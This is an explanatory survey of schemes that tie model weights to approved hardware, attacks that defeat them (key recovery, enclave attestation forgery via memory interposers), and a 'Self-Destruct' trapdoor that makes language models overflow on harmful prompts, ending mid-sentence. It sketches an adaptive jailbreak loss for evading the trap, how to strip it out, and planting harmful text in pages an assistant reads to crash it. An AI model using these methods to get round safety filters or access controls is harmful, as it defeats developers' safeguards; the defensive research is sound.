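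Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't choose the fastest way to divide up the work for each batch size, as ordinary software does. Schlögl and colleagues consider some loss of performance almost unavoidable in any fully repeatable system. They compare this to cryptographic software, whose developers accepted slower calculations after attackers learned to extract secret keys from small differences in timing.

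Getting the same result on different types of chip involves bigger trade-offs. Cooper and colleagues' kernels achieve it for matrix multiplication, but don't use NVIDIA's fast tensor cores. Converting a model to integer arithmetic also reportedly removes the differences, but can change the model's answers. Wimbauer and colleagues think it is unrealistic for everyone to use the same software and hardware at production scale, because operators have different budgets, models and speed requirements.

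## Models locked to particular hardware, from 2024

When a company installs a model on customers' phones, cars or servers, someone may copy the weights. Platforms differ in their number formats, speed and rounding, and some researchers have tried to use these differences to make copied weights work only on approved chips. An earlier approach put a secret key into the chip.

### A secret key in the chip

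Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). The developer picks a secret string of bits, trains the network with those bits in place and publishes the weights. Only approved chips contain the key, in memory that their owners can't read. Each key bit K controls one neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs:

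output = max(0, (−1)ᴷ × (weighted sum of inputs + bias))

When K is 1, the chip reverses the sign of the sum before setting negative values to zero. A neuron with a sum of 3 outputs 3 if K is 0, and 0 if K is 1. A chip without the right key therefore switches off some neurons that should be on, and switches on some that should be off. In tests on several networks and datasets, using the published weights without the key lowered accuracy by 73% to 80%.

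Someone who owns an approved chip can work out the key, however, as Li, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, presented in 2024. Their attacker has the published weights and a working chip that answers any input, and recovers the key one neuron at a time:

1. Use the weights to find an input for which the neuron's sum is exactly zero. Reversing the sign of zero changes nothing, so this step doesn't require that neuron's key bit.
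2. Find a small change to the input that raises this sum but leaves the other sums in the same layer alone.
3. Apply the change on the chip. If the output moves, the key bit is 0.
4. Apply the opposite change. If the output moves now, the chip is reversing the sum and the key bit is 1.

In some layers, no change to the input affects only one neuron. For those, the team trained a copy of the network to guess the remaining bits from the chip's outputs, then checked and corrected the guesses before moving to the next layer. They recovered every key bit in all twelve tests. A small digit classifier with 128 key bits took 444 queries and less than a second. The slowest case, a Vision Transformer with 196 key bits, took 95,808 queries and just under two hours.

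In the same tests, a ResNet-18 with randomly chosen wrong keys was still 94.9% to 95.2% accurate, compared with 95.2% with the right key, so a thief could have ignored the lock. Li and colleagues protected at most 196 neurons, probably too few for a wrong key to damage a network of that size. The attack requires an approved chip as well as the model file, but a thief who buys one chip can copy the model for everyone else.

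HPNN also needs secure storage for the key, which many cheap devices lack. *RBNN* (2021) instead took the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a physical property that varies randomly between chips and that a manufacturer can't reproduce. A common source is SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. When the power comes on, each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Older and Wiser*, created such differences deliberately by randomly ageing the circuits of approved chips. They then tuned image classifiers to the aged chips, and the classifiers were only 10% accurate on other chips.

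### Soft locks

In 2024, Clifford and colleagues looked for locks that work on ordinary chips. They call a lock soft if a thief can still run the model, but only slowly or with poor accuracy. To make one, the developer trains the finished model a little further with a loss that has two parts:

total loss = loss in the authorised format + λ × (ε − loss in the unauthorised format)²

The first part keeps the model accurate in the number format that approved chips use. The second pushes the loss in another format towards a high target ε. Clifford and colleagues set λ to 1 and ε to 5. A loss of 5 means the model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.7%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. They adapted the idea from the quantization backdoors of Hong and colleagues, but direct the damage at someone who steals the model.

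The tests of the lock used two image classifiers and simulated all the number formats in FP32 instead of running the models on different chips. Before locking, both classifiers were about 88% accurate, and changing the format changed their accuracy by at most one percentage point.

| Authorised → unauthorised format | ResNet-18, authorised | ResNet-18, unauthorised | ResNet-50, authorised | ResNet-50, unauthorised |
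|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 → 8-bit float | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| FP16 → INT8 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Another 16-bit float → INT8 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| INT8 → 8-bit float | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 0.65 when the format changed from FP32 to an 8-bit float. The lock failed between the two 8-bit formats, roughly halving accuracy in the authorised format and reducing it about as much in the other. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the two formats represent the weights too similarly for this training to separate them.

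The failed case matters most for tying a model to a chip. In the successful cases, the authorised format has more bits than the unauthorised one, so a thief can keep using the wider format. Nearly every chip in the team's comparison supports FP32, and all of them support FP16 or a variant of it. The stolen model would be slower and use more memory, but it would still be accurate.

A second soft lock uses pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. Some chips, including the A100 and H100, can skip many of these zeros and run faster. The developer trains the model to work unpruned and to fail once someone prunes it. An ordinary ResNet-18 loses no accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 25% of its weights are set to zero, but the locked version's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.10, which is no better than guessing. The lock does the most damage when the pruning is close to the percentage the developer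 chose. A developer who doesn't know how much a thief will prune can lock the model at 5%. This also ruined the model at higher pruning levels, but it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 3 points before any pruning.

Clifford and colleagues tried three ways around their soft locks:

- **Retraining.** At 50% pruning, the locked classifiers recovered most of their accuracy after about five epochs, or passes through the training data. At 5% and 25%, retraining did not bring them back to the accuracy of an unlocked model. The thief needs suitable training data for this.
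- **Noise.** Adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy in some cases and almost none in others. It needs no data and costs almost nothing, so a developer would have to test each locked model against it.
- **Emulation.** A chip that lacks the authorised format can imitate it in software. On an A6000, OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, processed 3,505 tokens a second with real INT8 arithmetic and 1,865 when FP32 arithmetic imitated INT8.

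Emulation also undermines the most promising mismatch in the chip comparison, the rarity of INT4 support. FP16 can represent every whole number that INT4 can, so a thief can reproduce an INT4 model on almost any chip. If the slowdown is about twofold, as in the OPT-2.7B test, renting twice as many GPUs makes up for it. A soft lock may deter a company that wants to save money by copying a competitor's model, but the extra rental cost is too small to stop someone who wants the model for a serious crime.

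### Hard locks

A hard lock scrambles a model's weights with a key that only approved hardware is supposed to produce. The approved chip derives the key from a measurement of itself and unscrambles the weights as it loads them. With a wrong key, the test model, a ResNet-18, fell from 95.4% accuracy to 10%. Clifford and colleagues proposed three sources for the key.

| Source of the key | What shares the same key | Size of the key (bits) |
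|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles needed for a fixed series of additions | Chips of the same model or family | At most 20 |
| Rounding errors in a fixed calculation | Similar chips with the same software | At most 2 per convolution |
| State of SRAM when the power comes on | A single chip, or a wider group if the developer prefers | More than 256 |

The simplest way to scramble the weights is standard encryption with the fingerprint as the key. But a thief who tries a wrong key gets evenly distributed numbers, whereas real weights cluster around zero, so a quick statistical check reveals that the key is wrong. To slow down guessing, the team also tried shuffling the weights into an order that depends on the key. A wrong key then yields the real weights in the wrong order, and the thief has to run the model to see whether it works. Their third method transforms the weights so that they are evenly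 distributed before encryption and reverses the transformation after decryption, so wrong keys produce numbers that look like real weights.

Trying one key on the test model took 0.3 seconds of processor time with plain encryption, 1.3 seconds with the transformation and 2.7 seconds with shuffling. A 20-bit clock count allows about a million keys, so trying them all against the slowest method takes

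2²⁰ × 2.7 seconds ≈ 2.8 million seconds ≈ 33 days

on one processor core, or about eight hours on a hundred. Larger models make each attempt slower, because the thief has to load and run more weights.

But most of those million values never occur. The team measured the clock count for 39 combinations of GPU and software and listed only ten different values. The RTX A6000, the A40 and the RTX 3090 Ti shared one of them. A thief could try all ten on the shuffled test model in 27 seconds. A complete list would have to cover more chips and software versions but might still contain only dozens of likely values. Even if each attempt took an hour on a large language model, a thief could try 50 values in about two days.

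A thief may not need to guess. The threat model assumes that the attacker has no approved hardware, but chips of the same model share the same count. Anyone can rent a common GPU for a few minutes and measure its count with the program printed in the paper.

Rounding errors give a longer fingerprint that isn't much harder to guess. The program runs a fixed calculation on batches of different sizes and turns the small differences between the results into a 256-bit hash. Hashing makes a value longer without making it less predictable. The team found 27 different fingerprints in 38 combinations of GPU and software, so a thief with this list would have 27 keys to try. Schlögl and colleagues found at most four different results for a single convolution, which gives the limit of two bits per convolution. The limit is lower in practice because the software's choices in different layers are related.

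Software updates are a further problem for honest users. On the RTX A6000, the rounding fingerprint changed when the machine learning framework PyTorch went from version 2.0 to 2.1, with everything else in the listing unchanged. An operator who installed that update would have lost access to the model until the developer supplied a new copy. The clock count changed when CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, went from version 11.8 to 12.1. Clifford and colleagues suggest that a lock could tolerate small variations, but a lock that accepts several values is easier to open by guessing.

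The SRAM key is far stronger because 256 bits are too many to guess, and a developer can choose memory cells whose starting values are unique to a single chip. About 5% of the cells may start with a different value from one power-up to the next, so the lock needs an error-correcting step to produce the same key each time. The scheme is then ordinary encryption with a key that comes from the chip. It protects a file that someone copies from a disk or intercepts on its way to a customer. However, the chip must hold the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can save them from there.

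Clifford and colleagues write that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security". They add that a skilled attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around the locks. They intend the locks to supplement established methods such as encryption and trusted execution environments.

### Encrypted weights in attested hardware

Unlike the locks above, a trusted execution environment, or enclave, protects a model while it runs. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the machine's operator never receives. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this separates three roles that usually go together, so that a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

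A developer can use an enclave to release weights only to approved machines:

1. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The machine starts the enclave, and the processor records a measurement of the software inside it.
3. The processor signs a report of this measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This step is called attestation. The GPU provides a similar report about itself.
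4. The developer checks both reports and sends the key only if they show genuine chips and approved software.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list three guarantees of confidential computing: the operator can't read the enclave's contents, the hardware detects tampering with its memory, and a remote party can verify which software is running. The protection covers the processor, the GPU and the connections between them. Of the ten AI chips that Clifford and colleagues compared in 2024, only the H100 and its successor, the H200, had such a feature.

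Estimates of how much enclaves slow a language model vary widely. On the H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reported a 4–8% loss in throughput, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported that users waited 21–30% longer for answers. (TDX is Intel's enclave technology for whole virtual machines.) Asad and Grunseid tested NVIDIA's newer B200 on a single machine, with the enclave on and off.

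| GPU and task | Slowdown (%) |
|---|---|
| H100, throughput | 4–8 |
| H100, waiting time, Mistral-7B | about 21 |
| H100, waiting time, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27–30 |
| B200, well-configured software | 1–3 |
| B200, standard software | 30–40 |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13 |

The arithmetic runs at full speed, but communication is slower because the processor and GPU have to encrypt what they send each other. Each instruction to start a calculation took 15.7 microseconds with the enclave on, compared with 3.45 without it. A language model may need well over a hundred such instructions for every token. In a synthetic test with 181 of them per step, the enclave made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software bundled all the instructions into one, each step took only 1.04 times as long. The slowdown is greatest for short prompts and small batches, as *EnclaveX* (2026) also found on the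 H200, because the GPU has less computing to do between messages.

The overhead is therefore acceptable for a provider that configures its software well. However, Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead and did not test whether the protection works.

### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025, researchers have shown that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat its enclaves with cheap equipment.

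In the conference summary *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called TEE.fail. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records all the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering.

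The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel's server processors encrypt it deterministically, so the same value at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. The attacker can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they reappear. The team used this method to recover an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine by observing a single signing operation. They could then sign reports for software that was not running in an enclave.

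The attack also defeated NVIDIA's protection, although the team never broke into a GPU's memory. With forged Intel reports, they could present the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. They ran a language model service outside any enclave, and it still passed NVIDIA's check. In step 4 of the procedure above, a developer would accept these reports and send the thief the key to the weights.

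The manufacturers' responses leave owners of current processors without a fix:

- AMD, whose enclaves the team also attacked, "does not plan to provide mitigations", according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It considers physical attacks outside the scope of its product.
- Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor, can't change the memory encryption.
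- NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

The weakness results from a deliberate trade-off between encryption strength and memory size. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, too little for most language models. The server version can protect up to a terabyte.

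*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer that costs $159 in parts and changes what the memory contains. To block a write, it causes an error and suppresses the signal that would report it. The memory module discards the new data, and the processor later reads the old data as if it were current. The old data still decrypts correctly because the encryption doesn't record when a value was written. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), no earlier active attack of this kind had worked on DDR5, the memory in current cloud servers.

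On Intel's TDX, an attacker can use *DDRop* to start a virtual machine with any software and overwrite its recorded measurement with that of an approved machine. The processor signs the false measurement, and the machine passes attestation. A thief could run a program that copies the weights while the developer sees a report for the approved software. Intel's stronger memory protection mode doesn't prevent this forgery. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the board. De Meulemeester and colleagues name data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways to get that access.

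Other attacks from 2026 need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) works on SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. AMD's security processor sets up protections by writing to memory, and an operator redirects those writes so that they never arrive. The operator can then read the enclave's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* lets an operator recover data from AMD enclaves through traces left in the processor's cache.

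A developer can reduce the physical risk by checking where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of enclaves now accept only processors in known, secure data centres. Attestation alone doesn't establish a machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

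How much an enclave protects the weights therefore depends on who owns the building. In a guarded data centre, a thief has to get past the guards or find a flaw in the software. On a server at a customer's own site, the customer has unlimited physical access, and $159 of parts may be enough to forge the attestation. Even so, enclaves make theft much harder than a clock count or a rounding fingerprint does, because a thief can look those up in a table.

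### What a lock could do for safety

A hardware lock restricts which chips can run a model but doesn't restrict the model's outputs, so a jailbreak prompt works as well on an approved chip as it would without the lock.

Locking a model to particular hardware improves safety by limiting what a thief can do with stolen weights. A thief who has usable weights can retrain the model to answer harmful requests, or run it without the provider's filters and monitoring. The thief can do neither if the stolen file is encrypted and the key stays in approved hardware. This protects only the stored file, because the unlocked weights must exist somewhere while the model is running. If someone extracts them, every copy made from them is also unlocked. A lock has no purpose for a model whose weights the developer has published openly.

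Clifford and colleagues also suggest that locks could help regulation by confining a model to supervised settings. For example, a medical model might run only on a scanner that a hospital has calibrated. They warn that this restriction could exclude people and organisations that can't afford approved hardware.

An enclave can do more than lock a model to a chip, because attestation covers the software as well as the hardware. A developer could release the key only to software that includes a filter for harmful requests, and a customer who removed the filter would fail the check. The developer could require a particular number format in the same way, which would help preserve any defence that stops working when a user switches from FP16 to BF16. The filter or number format would still have to be effective at stopping harmful answers, and a customer who could forge an attestation report could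 remove the filter or change the format.

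## A language model that overflows on harmful requests, 2026

Hardware locks and enclaves control where a model runs, but stopping harmful answers takes a separate filter. Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, built a filter into the weights. They altered a small part of a finished model so that harmful requests make it compute a number too large for its format. The result turns into NaN ("not a number"), and the user gets an error or a string of symbols instead of an answer. They call the method Self-Destruct, but it leaves the weights intact, and the model can still answer later harmless requests.

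The method is a defensive trapdoor, a hidden behaviour that the defender plants. Katz and colleagues mention earlier trapdoors in other kinds of network. Adi and others used a backdoor in 2018 to mark a network as its owner's property, and Shan and others used one in 2020 to help detect adversarial examples.

### Queries, keys and scores

Self-Destruct changes how a language model's attention compares tokens. While the model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. In Llama 3.2 1B, this list has 2,048 numbers. Each of the model's 16 layers has 32 attention heads, which work side by side. A head multiplies a token's hidden state h by two tables of weights to get a query q and a key k:

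q = h × W_q

k = h × W_k

The head then calculates a score for each pair of a token i and a token j, where j is either an earlier token or i itself:

score = (q of token i · k of token j) / √(length of q)

The dot means the head multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. Ordinary scores differ by a few points, and a token that scores 2 points higher than another gets about seven times as large a share.

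### Building the trap

Katz and colleagues look for patterns in the hidden states that appear with harmful requests but not with harmless ones. Each pattern is a direction, a vector of 2,048 numbers scaled to length 1. Multiplying a hidden state by a direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives the projection, which measures how strongly the pattern is present.

The construction has three steps:

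1. Run 500 harmless prompts through the model and collect their hidden states at one layer in a table H. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions that these hidden states use. The unused directions, V₀, have projections close to zero: H × V₀ ≈ 0.
2. Collect the hidden states of 260 harmful prompts in a table H′. Project them onto the unused directions, Z = H′ × V₀, and keep the directions with the largest projections.
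3. Multiply the chosen directions, M, by a huge number F, called the destruction factor, and add them to the query and key weights of one attention head:

new W_q = W_q + F × M

new W_k = W_k + F × M

Harmful prompts vary, so the team sorted them into groups of similar prompts and ran step 2 on each group. Eight groups with one direction each worked well for every model. In Llama 3.2 1B, where a query has 64 entries, the team repeated the eight directions eight times to fill the head.

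Harmless text may use directions that a sample of 500 harmless prompts doesn't. With one hidden state per prompt, 500 prompts can cover at most 500 of the 2,048 directions in Llama 3.2 1B, so at least 1,548 will look unused whatever the prompts contain. Katz and colleagues found that adding more harmless prompts improved the results and attributed this to a smoothing effect. A simpler explanation is that each new prompt can rule out one direction that only appeared to be unused.

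The team tried many combinations of layer, head and destruction factor on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They kept the combination with the largest gap between the share of harmful prompts that stopped the model and the share of harmless ones that did. The gap was more than 97 percentage points for every model, but the team used the same prompts to choose the settings, so this is not an independent test. The choice of layer mattered more than that of head. The final factors were between 1.47 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸.

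### From overflow to a halted answer

Suppose the destruction factor is 10¹⁸ and a harmful request has a projection of 20 onto one of the planted directions. The matching entries of the query and the key are then both 20 × 10¹⁸, or 2 × 10¹⁹, which BF16 can store. But their product is

(2 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10¹⁹) = 4 × 10³⁸

and the largest BF16 number is 3.39 × 10³⁸, so the score becomes infinity (Inf). Eight copies of the same direction add up, so a projection of about 6.5 would be enough. GPUs often add up BF16 products in FP32, but this doesn't prevent the overflow, because the largest FP32 number is only slightly larger.

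The overflow has to be positive to stop the model, because a score of minus infinity would only give that token an attention weight of zero. When the head compares a token with itself, the query and the key contain the same projection, so the product is a square and always positive.

The softmax then subtracts the infinite score from itself, which turns every share into NaN. The NaN enters the token's hidden state, spreads to every later token that the model compares with this one, and finally reaches the probabilities for the next word.

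The GPU doesn't stop, so the result depends on the software that picks the next token. In Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library, picking a token at random raises an error. If the software always picks the most probable token, it returns the same one repeatedly, and Llama 3 writes a line of exclamation marks. TensorFlow, another framework, either reports an error or passes the NaN along, depending on the operation.

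Katz and colleagues always picked the most probable token in their experiments to keep crashes from interrupting the tests. In their results, a model that "self-destructs" therefore usually produces repeated symbols.

### The trap on harmless prompts

The altered head is unlikely to work as before on harmless prompts, although Katz and colleagues reason that it does because these prompts have a projection of almost zero. With a destruction factor of 10¹⁸, a projection of only 0.001 gives query and key entries of 10¹⁵ and a score of about 10³⁰. This is well below the overflow limit, but ordinary scores differ by only a few units, so the softmax would saturate and give one token all the attention, regardless of the text.

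The trap adds less than 1 to the score only if the projection is smaller than 10⁻¹⁸. BF16 is far too imprecise for that. Rounding each added weight to BF16 changes it by up to 0.4%, and in a layer whose inputs are typically around 1, these errors alone would produce a projection of roughly 0.001.

The head's original weights probably disappear as well. A typical entry of a direction in Llama 3.2 1B is about 0.02, so a typical added weight is about 2 × 10¹⁶. BF16 numbers of that size are 1.4 × 10¹⁴ apart, so adding an original weight such as 0.03 leaves the stored value unchanged. The same happens in FP32.

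If this reasoning is right, the altered head no longer performs its original function on any prompt. The model can still answer questions because it has 511 other heads. Llama 3.2 1B uses each set of keys for four heads, so the enlarged keys could also impair three of the others by saturating them. The accuracy tests would show any overall damage, but Katz and colleagues did not report what the altered head does on harmless text.

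### Results on ten models

The team tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion weights, all in BF16, on four collections of attacks. MalwareGen contains requests for malicious code, and PromptInject contains attempts to override the model's instructions. PAIR uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another, and AutoDAN generates jailbreaks automatically. The team measured accuracy and false alarms on four sets of ordinary questions. PIQA and SIQA test everyday physical and social knowledge, and OpenBookQA and ARC test school science. The team drew 100 prompts at random from each collection and used the HarmBench classifier to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

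| Average over four datasets (%) | Attack success, original | Attack success, with trap | False alarms, original | False alarms, with trap | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 3B | 13.3 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 20.8 | +3.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44.8 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | −3.2 |
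| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 12.8 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.5 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | +1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 |

Across the ten models, the average attack success rate fell from 20.5% to 5.6%. The largest improvement was on Mistral 7B, where AutoDAN's success rate fell from 54% to 1%. On Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate of requests for malicious code fell from 75% to 12%.

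PromptInject was harder to stop. Its success rate fell only from 21% to 20% on Mistral 7B, and rose from 13% to 18% on Llama 3.2 1B. With 100 prompts, a five-point rise could easily be chance, but the trap didn't help there. The harmful prompts used to build the trap may not have resembled attempts to override instructions.

The trap stopped 6.0% of ordinary questions on average, compared with 0.6% for the original models. Llama 3.2 3B did worst, failing on 36% of the PIQA questions. The gap of more than 97 points during calibration did not predict this. The questions probably differed from the 500 harmless prompts in ways that triggered the trap. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a 6% false-alarm rate would stop about 60 harmless requests for every harmful one.

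The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Falcon3 7B's score on ARC, a test of school science, rose from 42% to 86% with the trap, though nothing in the method would make a model better at science. The original Llama 3.2 3B scored 1% on PIQA, a two-choice test where guessing would give 50%. Both results suggest that the scoring often missed correct answers because of how the model wrote them. An overall change of a few points may therefore reflect answer format as much as any damage from the trap.

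Katz and colleagues compared Self-Destruct with defences that don't need a second model, including a filter for gibberish, SmoothLLM (which checks how the model reacts to small changes in the prompt) and a self-check, which asks the model whether a text is harmful. They write that Self-Destruct had the lowest average attack success rate on every model except Llama 3.2 1B, but their detailed results show a second exception, Falcon3 7B, where the rate was 4.5% with the self-check and 6.5% with Self-Destruct. On Gemma 2 9B the two methods tied at 2.0%, although the self-check raised far more false alarms. Self-Destruct's clearest advantage is speed, because the altered head takes no longer to run than the original, while a self-check requires another run of the model.

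A second judge, Gemma 3 27B, ranked the defences in a similar order. Some figures in the paper's text don't match its detailed results. For Mistral 7B on MalwareGen, the drop is from 67% to 4% in the text but from 56% to 6% in the results. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the method by early December 2026.

The team also used the trap in two other ways. First, they made a secret passcode, such as "CRASH THE SYSTEM", trigger the overflow. A developer could send the passcode to a suspicious service to check whether it was running a copied model. This worked almost perfectly on two models. Second, the trap stopped three models on every tested question from BBQ, a collection of questions about social stereotypes, while they still answered nearly all ordinary prompts. Katz and colleagues describe this as complete suppression of biased responses, but a model that halts also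 can't give the unbiased answer that a BBQ question has. The trap may have only learned to recognise the wording of BBQ questions.

### Attacks that use gradients

None of the attacks in the main results was computed against the models under test, so Katz and colleagues ran two more kinds of test, both of which ended in NaN.

The researchers first tried to remove the trap by fine-tuning the models, on ordinary instructions and on harmful and harmless prompts separately. Every attempt failed at the first training step, even when they changed the optimiser, batch size or GPU. The gradients were NaN even for harmless examples that didn't set off the trap, probably because backpropagation multiplies by the huge added weights again.

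An honest user who wants to adapt a protected model to medical or legal texts would run into the same problem. They could probably avoid it by training only the layers after the trap, because the gradients would not pass through the trap. Harmful examples would still overflow during the forward pass.

The second test used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a jailbreak that uses gradients to compute text to add to the end of a request. The attack had full access to a protected Llama 3.2 model but made no progress because its gradients were invalid. This failure is due to gradient masking, so it is only weak evidence about whether a successful jailbreak exists.

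The team also computed the added strings on the original model and tried them on the protected one. They all failed because the overflow happened near the end of the request. In these models a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing an attacker adds afterwards can undo an overflow. The result therefore covers only attacks that add text after the request. Putting text before the request or rewording it changes the hidden states that the trap depends on.

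An adaptive attacker with the weights of both models would not need gradients from the protected one. Up to the altered layer, the two models compute identical hidden states. The attacker could search on the original model for a prompt that minimises

jailbreak loss + λ × Σ max(0, |h · m| − c)²

The first term rewards a harmful answer, and the second penalises any token whose projection onto a planted direction m exceeds a safe limit c. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Both terms have ordinary gradients because the original model contains no trap. An attacker who can only send prompts could keep rewording a request and learn from each failure whether the trap caused it. No published work has tested either attack, so the trap's resistance to adaptive jailbreaks is unknown.

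### Removing the trap

Katz and colleagues call the trap "relatively easy to uncover and revert" for users with access to the parameters. They point out that the weights of models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 typically have no more than two digits before the decimal point. A search for weights above 100,000 would therefore reveal the altered head, and setting those weights to zero would disable the trap.

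Zeroing the weights should reduce accuracy only slightly if the trap had already erased the head's original function. Zeroing is unnecessary for the ten models in the study because anyone can download the originals.

A user may soon not need to know how to do this. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) copied an open model with 27 billion weights and replaced eight rows of one weight table in the copy with random noise. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupted. It found the damaged table and wrote new values for it, without training and without reading the original weights. The copy had solved none of the mathematics problems before the repair and solved 33% afterwards. It also recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. Fan and colleagues did not test a planted trap, and smaller models of the same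 family failed at the repair. But Self-Destruct's added weights may be easier to find, because they are larger by a factor of around 10¹⁸, while the noise was only 200 times as large as the usual variation in the weights.

Katz and colleagues expect the trap to hold when the attacker doesn't know about it or when someone other than the attacker runs the model. Publishing the method and its code made the first condition harder to rely on. An ordinary chatbot service meets the second.

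### Other chips and number formats

The paper contradicts itself about whether the trap was tested on different platforms. Katz and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not evaluate performance across hardware configurations, but in an appendix they report identical behaviour on six types of NVIDIA GPU, on Apple chips, with three versions of the attention software and with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. They give no figures for these tests.

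The appendix's claim is plausible because the trap relies on the range of the number format, not on small rounding differences, and BF16 has the same range on every chip that supports it. Rounding should matter only for prompts that produce values very close to the limit of that range.

Katz and colleagues tested the trap only in BF16, but they expect it to work in FP32 too. The likely effects of changing the number format follow from the arithmetic.

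The largest finite value in FP16 is 65,504, so converting the model to FP16 would turn a trap weight of 2 × 10¹⁶ into infinity. Every prompt, harmful or not, would then produce NaN, and the model would be useless until someone removed the trap. A user whose older GPU lacks BF16 could cause this by accident.

A developer could instead build the trap for FP16 from the start, which would solve the problem of saturation. To work cleanly, the trap has to push harmful requests past the largest value Ω while adding less than 1 to the scores of harmless ones. Scores grow with the square of the projection, so

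harmful projection / harmless projection ≥ √Ω

For BF16, √Ω is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and no model separates harmful from harmless text that sharply. For FP16, √Ω is only 256. With a destruction factor of 14, a projection of 20 gives a score of 280 × 280 = 78,400, which overflows, while a projection of 0.001 adds only 0.0002 to the score. The added weights would also be small enough that a search for unusually large values would miss them. But the trap would stop working if a user switched to BF16, and it could fail even in FP16 if the software calculates the scores in FP32, as many fast attention programs do.

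The effect of converting to INT4 depends on how the software groups the weights. If a whole table shares one scale, the trap would raise that scale to about 10¹⁶, and every other head in the table would round to zero. With small groups, the trap would probably survive, because the groups in the altered head contain only trap weights and would roughly keep their proportions. However, software often stores the scales in FP16, where a scale of 10¹⁵ or more would become infinity and make the 4-bit model fail on every prompt. Developers who publish a protected model in BF16 can't assume that the quantized copies other people make will be protected, or even usable.

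### Shared servers and deliberate crashes

Katz and colleagues processed one prompt at a time, but commercial servers process requests in batches. The matrix calculations keep the requests separate, so a NaN in one should not reach another. The step that picks the next token is riskier, because if the software checks the whole batch at once and raises an error on finding a NaN, one harmful request would also end the other users' answers in that batch.

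Leftover values in memory could cause another problem. Servers reuse the memory that held one user's keys for the next user's, and some programs multiply old entries by zero to cancel them. An old NaN would still be NaN after this and could spoil the answer to a harmless request. Katz and colleagues report that the trap works in vLLM but don't describe what happens to other requests, so both risks remain untested.

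If a harmful prompt can crash a server, anyone can crash it on purpose, even without being a customer. Someone could hide a harmful sentence in a web page or an email, and an AI assistant that reads it would stop working. A criminal could put one in the comments of a malicious program to halt a model that scans code for threats. A dishonest supplier could plant a trap triggered by a competitor's name. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse the mechanism for attacks.

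An operator can reduce the damage by checking each request for NaN separately and returning a standard refusal. At that point, however, the overflow is no longer doing much. The operator could calculate the same projection in ordinary code and refuse when it exceeds a limit:

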